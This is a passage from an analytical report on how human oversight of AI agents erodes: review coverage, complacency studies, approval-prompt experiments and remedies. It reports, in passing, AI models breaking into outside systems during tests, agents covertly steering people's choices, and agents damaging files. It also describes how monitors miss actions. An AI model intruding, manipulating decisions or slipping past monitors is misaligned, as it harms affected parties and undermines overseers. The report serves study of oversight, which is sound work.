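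The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then studied how the company carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

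The 26% covers work that Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. By this definition, all of that work still has a human approver, and Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous. The figure therefore doesn't show that companies increasingly hand over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a sign of this in their summary, but later call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover. Still, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can supervise and approve work in this sense without understanding it.

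### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic's staff study comes close to a real example of the 11-minute customs file. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, conclude that faster agents make human attention the bottleneck. In Claude sessions, the agent spends about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Without these waits, the average session could finish in a fifth of the time.

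But agents wait for people for reasons other than review, such as when the user is away or hasn't decided what to ask for next. The 80% is therefore only an upper limit on the delay from review, and the actual delay could be much smaller.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle clerk, who still draws wages. The employee who complained of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" was presumably running several at once so some could work while others waited. This makes waiting less of a problem, although it leaves less attention for each agent.

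There is better evidence that people read less of what agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two researchers may not represent the whole company, but Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had risen while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. Accounts that run fleets of automated agents drew far fewer comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of review, since a reviewer may read good code closely and have nothing to add.

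Reading everything that agents write isn't a realistic standard. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need about half their working week to do it. Engineers would presumably need more, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. "Meta-work", such as building visibility tools and monitoring what agents are doing, rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. This suggests that a firm in a hurry may replace reading with more distant supervision, and nobody has published how many errors that catches.

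### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic leaves most of the checking to automated monitors. One examines actions before the agent takes them. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor checks transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to people.

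Pistillo and colleagues put human review at less than 0.01% of agent activity in their summary, but at about 0.0001% or less in their chapter on review. Anthropic's monitor flags one to two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. If people read 50 of those transcripts, they review between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total, or one in every one to two million.

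The figure in the summary is therefore correct but very loose, since 0.01% would allow people to read 5,000 to 10,000 transcripts a week. It may be so loose because it also has to cover OpenAI, whose disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' transcripts went to review. People at Anthropic read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

These percentages cover only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An engineer who asks Claude for code and reads the result is also reviewing it, but nobody counts that, so the share of agents' work that a person looks at must be far higher than one in a million.

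Low coverage also needn't mean that people miss much. If agents caused 20 serious problems a week and the monitor ranked all 20 among its top 50, people would see every one. If there were 200, people would see a quarter at best. How many problems people catch also depends on the monitor and the readers. Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI summarizes the flagged transcripts and people review them, according to its August risk report, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues.

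Speed doesn't explain why the number is 50. People read these transcripts after the agent has acted, so reading more wouldn't delay it. At an assumed 10 minutes each, reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take about 417 people working full time, which would be expensive but possible for a company with more than 3,500 employees. Anthropic has evidently judged that this isn't worth the staff, as one would expect from a firm that weighs costs. The agents' speed matters because it created so many transcripts. Reading all 50 to 100 million of them at the same pace would take at least 200,000 people.

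A small review team also has little spare capacity for a surge in flags. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, but probably not the hundred times faster needed to clear the flags in a week.

### When a person does look

Human review isn't always the slow part of a process. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run until 2.5 hours later. A faster way to halt the agent would have helped much more than removing the reviewer, which would have saved very little time.

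Anthropic's Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It later extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, which suggests that the earlier monitoring had gaps.

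Nothing in the letter shows that haste caused those gaps, so they don't clearly support the speed argument. An audit of the April transcripts wouldn't have delayed the tests. Perhaps nobody in a fast-moving company found time to set one up, or perhaps nobody thought that tests in a supposedly sealed environment needed one.

### The decisions that people keep

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

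The contrast between DeepMind's and Anthropic's figures may be smaller than it looks. "Steering" can mean giving a single instruction, and someone also steers the work that Claude "leads", so a company could report 26% by Anthropic's measure and 88% by DeepMind's without contradiction. Neither figure measures review, because a person can steer an agent towards a feature and merge the code without reading it.

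DeepMind's lack of speed-up fits the bottleneck argument quite well. If people still take part in seven of every eight changes, faster code generation should have only a modest effect. But the bottleneck could also be something other than human review, such as waiting for computing power to run experiments, in which case removing reviewers wouldn't help much.

At all the companies that Pistillo and colleagues cover, people still set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. These responsibilities belong to chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of safety policies. In one Anthropic project, though, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the direction.

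Even firms motivated by speed would probably leave go/no-go decisions to people, because these decisions are rare. Suppose a model takes four months to develop and a committee takes a week to approve its release. The week is about 6% of the total, so few people would fight to save it. If AI cut development to four weeks, the committee's week would be 20% of the total, and if AI cut development to one week, it would be half. So the fact that people make these decisions in 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems that they will keep making them.

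Who prepares the options also matters. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favor. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86% of the choices. A committee that reads only an agent's summary before approving a release may be influenced in a similar way.

### Freight quotes in half a minute

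The freight broker C.H. Robinson gives speed as a main reason for automating its truckload quotes, which its AI agent now sends in about 32 seconds. If a person had to spend one minute approving each quote, the reply would take about 92 seconds, and review would make up 65% of that. Customers who used to wait up to 20 minutes would hardly mind. But at the 2024 volume of over 11,000 emails a day, the checks would take 183 hours, a full eight-hour day for 23 people. Because emails arrive unevenly, quotes would also pile up at busy times, and outside office hours they would wait until morning.

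Under C.H. Robinson's published routine, no type of request needs approval, and account teams give feedback only afterwards. The review rule predicts this for a firm in a hurry. The company's slides don't report how much feedback the teams give or how many bad prices they find, which would show whether the audit has any substance.

Processing time fell by only 23% in customs work, where human brokers still do the later checks, compared with about 97% for a truckload quote that used to take the full 20 minutes. Part of the difference must come from the work itself, since a customs file is more complicated than a price. But Amdahl's law also predicts a smaller gain where people keep a step. C.H. Robinson accepted the smaller gain, probably because a wrong customs declaration can get a shipment stopped at the border, while a slightly wrong price costs some profit on one load.

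The speed argument is harder to apply to its ocean and air quotes. Even with a five-minute human check, an air quote would take about eight minutes instead of a day, if someone was free to do the check. So a firm can drop a check in the name of speed even when its service is already so fast that customers wouldn't notice the time saved.

### A rival that skips the check

A delay loses a firm more business when its competitors are fast. A five-minute delay won't lose a broker any loads if every broker takes a day to answer. But once one broker answers in 30 seconds, the others may lose loads that customers would have given them a year earlier. A firm that wants to keep its approvals can then feel forced to drop them.

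In a simple version with made-up payoffs, two firms split a market worth 20. If one firm drops review and its rival keeps it, the first firm takes 4 from the rival because it is faster. Dropping review costs a firm 3 in errors.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 6 |
| Firm drops review | 14 − 3 = 11 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The firm does better by dropping review whatever its rival does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the rival keeps review, and 7 instead of 6 if the rival drops it. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop review and get 7, when both could have had 10. If errors cost the firm 5 instead of 3, it would do better by keeping review in either case. So competition removes review only where the business a firm can win by being faster exceeds its own losses from errors, regardless of the losses to outsiders.

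A freight broker that replies faster wins one load, then has to compete again when the next email arrives. AI companies may have more to lose from being slow. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that, once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". If that is right, a company that is delayed by a few weeks loses much more than a few weeks of sales, and the 4 in the table should be far larger.

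A company that wants to cut review for its own reasons can also blame competition, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the pressure is real. Competition doesn't always reward the fastest firm, since customers can leave a broker whose prices turn out to be wrong. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that errors surface quickly in software. In legal work, only a qualified practitioner can tell whether the result is any good. Customers are therefore more likely to punish a careless software firm than a careless legal one, whose errors may stay hidden for years.

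### Faster, rarer and better-placed checks

A firm that doesn't want to spend 10 minutes checking everything could try to make the check faster instead of dropping it. In the customs example, a two-minute check would cut the total from 11 minutes to 3. But for review to take only 14% of the total, as it did with the clerk, the check would have to last 10 seconds. Better tools can help reviewers a lot, but it's hard to believe they could make reviewers 60 times faster without causing them to miss more.

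AI companies do use this approach. At Anthropic, AI filters and summarizes flagged transcripts before people see them, and employees build tools to keep track of their agents. Their use of it doesn't settle whether one AI system can replace a human reader of another. Machines can check at least some outputs. OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) while resolving the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading them all would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years, full-time. Nobody needed to do so because a computer verified the result, but most business decisions don't come with a proof that a computer can check.

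Sampling saves far more time. If people check one customs file in 20, checking adds an average of 30 seconds per file instead of 10 minutes. Bodkin and colleagues propose an unusual kind of sampling for AI research. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to pause its development and any release that depends on it until they could. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

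This would give an audit some of the force of an approval, with little delay for most work. The threat may also help by itself, since people tend to check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. But the idea remains a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme at a leading AI company that makes continued development depend on such a test. Anthropic's review of its 50 transcripts is closer to triage, in which people see only what a monitor has ranked highest.

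A firm can also keep human approval for steps it can't undo. If one file in 100 needs approval, the average delay is six seconds, although that one file still takes 11 minutes. This reply has the best record in practice. AI companies keep people in charge of releases, and C.H. Robinson keeps them in customs compliance. The approach can fail if the agent or manager sorting the files doesn't recognize a dangerous one before it goes out.

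In 2026, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments stay paused until someone can review them manually. The company therefore let human review delay its work, which the bottleneck argument in its simplest form would not predict. But a new automated classifier allowed much of the training to restart, so this is less of an exception than it first appears.

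### Agreeing to slow down

The rivals in the table above could also agree to keep review, which would give each of them 10 instead of 7. But each could still gain 1 by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to check on each other.

Many people in the industry would like an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on the pace of AI development, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The proposals that Bodkin and colleagues describe include checkpoints tied to what models can do, caps on the computing power for research that makes models more capable, and a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model for AI research. The wait would affect review most directly, because it would give people time to examine a model before it starts producing work faster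 than they can read it.

Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If all rival companies did this, it could help them trust an agreement. The first attempts have been incomplete. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far, the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

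Companies have slowed down on their own. Besides Anthropic's pause, OpenAI halted some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*). Both companies acted after their own failures, without needing a rival's promise to do the same. An agreement among rivals is the only response not yet seen in practice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which published the 26% figure in September 2026, still described coordination as something that would change the company's numbers if it happened.

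## The case that attention fades whatever the reason for automating

People stop looking closely at a system that usually works, so a firm can keep every reviewer and approval step and still lose most of its oversight. Reviewers still check every output but catch fewer errors, even though nobody decided to weaken oversight. If this is right, it makes little difference whether the firm automated to save on wages, fill vacancies or answer customers faster.

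In the earlier example, each catch saves the firm $200, review costs 50 cents per decision, and 200 errors per 100,000 decisions got through when 1% of decisions were wrong. Suppose the system improves so that only 0.4% of decisions are wrong, but the reviewer gets used to seeing good work and catches only 40% of the errors. Now 240 errors get through, more than before the improvement. Review saves only 32 cents per decision, less than it costs, so a manager who measured it would want to drop it. A reviewer who still caught 80% of the errors would have saved 64 cents per decision, more than the cost of review.

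### The operator in the control room

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the problem, and deals mainly with industrial plants and partly with aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

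Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

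A computer that makes better decisions than its operator is also hard to check. Bainbridge argues that a person can't verify such decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A freight clerk can see that $40 is the wrong price for a long haul, but not that $2,140 should have been $2,060.

Taking over is no easier, because skills decay without use. An operator who once ran the plant smoothly may be clumsy after months of watching, and has to step in just when something unusual is happening. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, which conflicts with a firm's aim if it automated to save money.

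*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies, and some of its argument applies better to control rooms than to offices. A customs broker who checks one file after another has something new to read each time, unlike an operator watching a steady dial. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

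### Gauges in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ten years after Bainbridge's paper. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to catch any faults the software missed.

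The software caught a constant share of the faults for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the faults it missed than the other participants were.

An earlier report on 24 participants gives more detail. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, programmed 16 faults into every ten minutes, of which the software caught 14 at its high setting and 9 at its low one. Participants knew that the software could miss faults and that they had to supervise it, but the researchers also told them to focus on steering and fuel. After the first 40 minutes, participants whose software changed settings were catching over 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software stayed at one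 setting improved little. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the second group improved but still didn't catch up.

Among people whose software performed consistently, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 14 of every 16 faults or 9. Some of them stopped watching even software that missed seven of every 16, apparently because it always behaved the same way. A firm therefore can't count on a mediocre system to keep its reviewers alert. However, even the better setting was far less reliable than most firms would accept from software that sends quotes to customers.

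A person and software working together can catch fewer faults when the software is better. The software whose reliability varied caught 11.5 of 16 faults on average, and a person who caught 80% of the other 4.5 would bring the total to about 15.1. With software that always caught 14, the person would have to catch 55% of the remaining two to match that total. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people and software together performed better when the software's reliability varied.

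### Complacency or a full workload

In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught faults very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed later research and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review reached similar conclusions about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence or without looking for any, and argued that the two problems overlap.

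This seems to contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but the experiments tested a busier task. Every ten minutes, participants had between two and seven faults to catch that the automation had missed, whereas a reviewer of a good commercial system might wait a week for an error.

The word "complacency" may also be unfair. A person told to focus on steering who seldom looks at the gauges may be dividing their attention sensibly. Missing a fault is a lapse only if looking more often would have been worth the worse steering. Although faults get through in either case, the distinction should matter to a firm because a warning might help a careless reviewer but not one who has too much to do.

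If workload is the cause, the reason for automating matters after all. A firm cutting costs may give its reviewers a second task, such as the event tagging that Uber's test operators had to do while watching the road. A firm in a hurry may send each reviewer more to approve, and a firm short of staff may keep its reviewers on longer shifts. These are guesses, since the experiments compared only kinds of software and workload.

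### Programmers who checked and still missed

The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues more closely resembles work with an AI agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and in two it visibly failed the checks.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, because a comment explained each problem and they couldn't finish the task until the checks passed. They fixed only 39% of the silent defects. Their average confidence on those tasks was 4.13 out of 5, and 79% of the ratings for missed defects were a 4 or 5. In the first round, programmers who missed the defect averaged 4.12 and those who fixed it averaged 4.30, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about who had fixed it by asking how sure they were.

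In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, the participant did some checking beyond what the study required. But in 23 tasks the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks the participant produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for people who missed it.

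The evidence that attention faded is weaker. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That looks like complacency returning after one success, though the second figure comes from six people. Detection improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done between the rounds, and this feedback may have outweighed any fading, though practice may also have helped.

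Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize. The programming study also provides little evidence that people will adapt. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, though skill at Python did help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but both groups were small.

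### One dangerous command among dozens

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which wanted to stop relying on them. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action by default. In August 2026 Anthropic began switching users to a mode in which an automated check reviews the actions instead, and published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

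A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

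| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check for every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. Testers refused only 5.2% of the commands that the check let through, where a refusal would have made a difference, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

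Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits the idea that attention fades, but most of the problem was there from the start, since even fresh testers missed five out of six commands. The figures also compare different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly all along.

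The test probably put human reviewers at a disadvantage. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of work. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was justifying a change of default, and it says that business customers who adopted the new mode merge or submit about 25% more code changes. These objections can't easily explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the real gap could be much smaller.

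In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic treats this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the figure is weak evidence by itself. If 99% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. People reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

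### What developers say about their own approvals

Surveys and incident reports from outside Anthropic also describe careless approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

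Code review doesn't make up for a careless approval, because an action can do damage that never appears in the finished code. For example, an agent might delete a file unrelated to the feature the developer is reviewing.

Wu and colleagues also found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied more by developer than by activity. If that is true within a single firm, two people with the same job there could keep very different amounts of oversight, whatever the firm's reason for buying the agent.

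Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An approval can therefore reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. A firm that sees reviewers approving more often in its logs may wrongly conclude that the agent has improved.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an alert reviewer could have approved many of those commands. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how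 often careless approval does harm.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's usage data offer the best evidence that attention doesn't simply decline with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session people did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions behind them.

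Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they go from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, that would be a move from a gate to a switch, and it needn't weaken oversight. An experienced user who lets 50 harmless commands run and stops a harmful one supervises better than a beginner who approves all 51.

Part of the rise in interruptions may result from automatic approval itself, though. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one when the prompt appears, but someone using automatic approval has to interrupt to refuse it. A user who switches could therefore object to as many actions as before and still interrupt more often.

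The reasons people give for interrupting don't suggest they are watching closely for danger either. In 32% of cases they were adding technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Corrections are a form of oversight, but they mostly keep the work on course. Claude itself classified these reasons, which adds some uncertainty.

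The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account of the same figures, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but they still let about 91 turns in 100 run without interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone changed.

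The share of actions with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks that customers' agents carried out to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Claude Code partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But this helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so it doesn't catch confident mistakes.

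The February and August studies can both be right, because the first measures what people did and the second measures what they caught. A developer may interrupt often to steer the agent towards a better design and still click through a dangerous command, because steering and spotting danger take different kinds of attention.

### Whether a machine should do the checking

Anthropic's experiment suggests that replacing an inattentive person with machine review strengthens effective oversight. People missed 910 dangerous commands, while the automated check missed 116. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the automated check to miss as many as people did, which could happen if firms respond by running far more agents.

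Anthropic's evidence from real work suggests the same thing, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In Apollo Research's tests with artificial attacks, the automated check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

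People fared better in an independent comparison, Yan's experiment on permission rules, which also tested an automated reviewer. The reviewer blocked 14.5 percentage points more of the agent's overreach than participants who wrote rules did, and participants who approved each action blocked about 20 points more than the rule writers. Those who approved each action therefore did at least as well as the reviewer, and the difference of roughly six points could be chance.

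The two tests gave people different tasks. Yan's participants made only a few decisions, so they didn't have time to get bored. The decisions were about everyday matters such as email and purchases, so participants could compare each action with a request they understood. Overreach was also common. Anthropic's testers had to spot one dangerous technical command among dozens of routine ones. People are probably better at judging a few decisions about what they want than at screening a long stream of commands, though nobody has tested this directly.

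Automated checks also miss some mistakes. Anthropic's check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. An action that does the wrong job without causing that kind of damage would pass. If a freight agent sends a customer a quote with the wrong price, it destroys nothing, but the broker still loses money. A firm that replaced its quote reviewer with this kind of check would therefore get a different kind of oversight.

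Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm isn't working. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, ran its automated reviewer repeatedly on the same cases, found some where the verdict changed, and tightened the reviewer. Developers watching the tool would have struggled to notice the problem, because each of them saw only one verdict. Testing an automated check is more important than watching it, because a flaw in one company's check exposes every customer at once, whereas ten thousand tired human reviewers will miss different commands on different days.

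People still review some actions under these systems. Cursor reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption for the user, because the agent can often find a safer way to continue. If a check in Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Rarer prompts could help, since people may look harder at them than at frequent ones. But people also get the hardest cases after long periods without practice, which is close to what Bainbridge warned about.

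Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). That advice is reasonable if such changes are rare enough to get real attention, but a firm that makes 200 of them a day is asking its staff to do what the testers failed to do.

Machine review strengthens oversight only if people can do more than approve commands. They need to set limits on what the agent may do, which requires knowing what would hurt the business. They also need to test the machine reviewer on cases where they know the right answer, and read some of what it allowed. Somebody must be able to stop the agent and finish the job by hand. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.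 Reversibility is particularly useful when a person reviews inattentively, because they can still undo an action they should have stopped.

A firm that uses machine review as a reason to dismiss everyone who understands the work will have nobody left to do these things. The first year's figures might look excellent, because machine review would catch far more than the human reviewers did.

### Planted errors, feedback and rotation

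The most direct remedy is to plant known errors among the real work, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends as a way to measure detection. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or retraining. Planting also gives reviewers more errors to find. If one real decision in 1,000 is wrong, adding ten planted errors per 1,000 decisions makes errors about 11 times as common.

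The tests so far provide better support for planting errors to measure oversight than for planting them to improve it. Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect a planted error, and it exposed a weakness that 97% approval couldn't. But the testers didn't get feedback and another try, so the study doesn't show whether they would have improved. Dissanayake's participants did much better after seeing their results, though practice may have contributed. The flight simulator experiments showed that varying reliability kept people alert, but the software's failures were real rather than planted.

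Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep the operator awake, because the operator would stop trusting it. In a study Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A planted error is less damaging than a real failure if the firm removes it in time, but reviewers who know that most of the errors they find are fake may start treating a real one as another test.

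Planting enough errors to measure one reviewer's catch rate also takes effort. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A large firm can plant 100 errors per reviewer over a few months, while a small one might only be able to measure an average across its whole team.

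Rotation has been tested less than its popularity suggests. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate every ten minutes between doing a task by hand and leaving it to software. Participants did some of their other tasks better while the software was helping, and showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. But they noticed only 25% to 50% of the oddities in the software's work, depending on the task. The researchers had deliberately avoided encouraging them to search for oddities, so this isn't a fair test of a motivated reviewer, but it does show that short spells of manual work don't automatically make people watch well. The experiment lasted an afternoon, so it also can't show whether rotation preserves skills over several years.

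Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. At one automated plant, night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were there to stop them. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI for the same purpose. They also propose enforced breaks, having reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the agent's, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved. A developer who supervises their own agent lacks that separation, because refusing a command delays their own project.

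Most of these remedies need more staff time, so the reason for automating may affect whether a firm adopts them. An hour of manual practice in an eight-hour shift takes up 12.5% of a reviewer's time. A firm that is cutting costs has to pay for that hour, a firm in a hurry loses the automated output, and a firm that couldn't find enough reviewers has nobody to cover for the one who is practicing. Better displays, like the one Hossain and colleagues tested, are easier to adopt because they add only seconds to each decision.

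## The case that stakes, law and past failures set the level of oversight

A bank that wires $2 million to the wrong account may never get the money back. It will probably still require a person to approve large transfers, whether it bought its AI agent to save wages, cover vacancies or pay suppliers faster. On this view, firms keep people involved where an error is expensive, hard to undo or hard to spot, or where a law, an insurer or a business partner requires it. Someone who knows these things about a task can predict its oversight almost as well without knowing why the firm automated it.

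Some of the freight cases fit this explanation. C.H. Robinson lets AI send quotes without approval but keeps brokers on customs paperwork. Aurora wanted its cabs empty, but it kept an observer behind the wheel for as long as it used trucks from a manufacturer that asked for one.

In the review rule, the stakes are L, the loss avoided per error caught. This view is effectively that L varies far more between tasks than the cost of review does. If an error costs $5 on one task and $2 million on another, it hardly matters whether a reviewer costs 50 cents or $2.50. The reason for automating could still change the decision on tasks between those extremes, which include a lot of office work.

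### Undoing an action and checking it

Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes sorting financial tasks by how serious and reversible a decision is, and by how well someone can verify it independently. The sorting works for supply chains too. The four tasks here are illustrations, and the last column follows Sisodia's matrix:

| Task | Can the firm undo it? | Is it easy to check? | Who should act |
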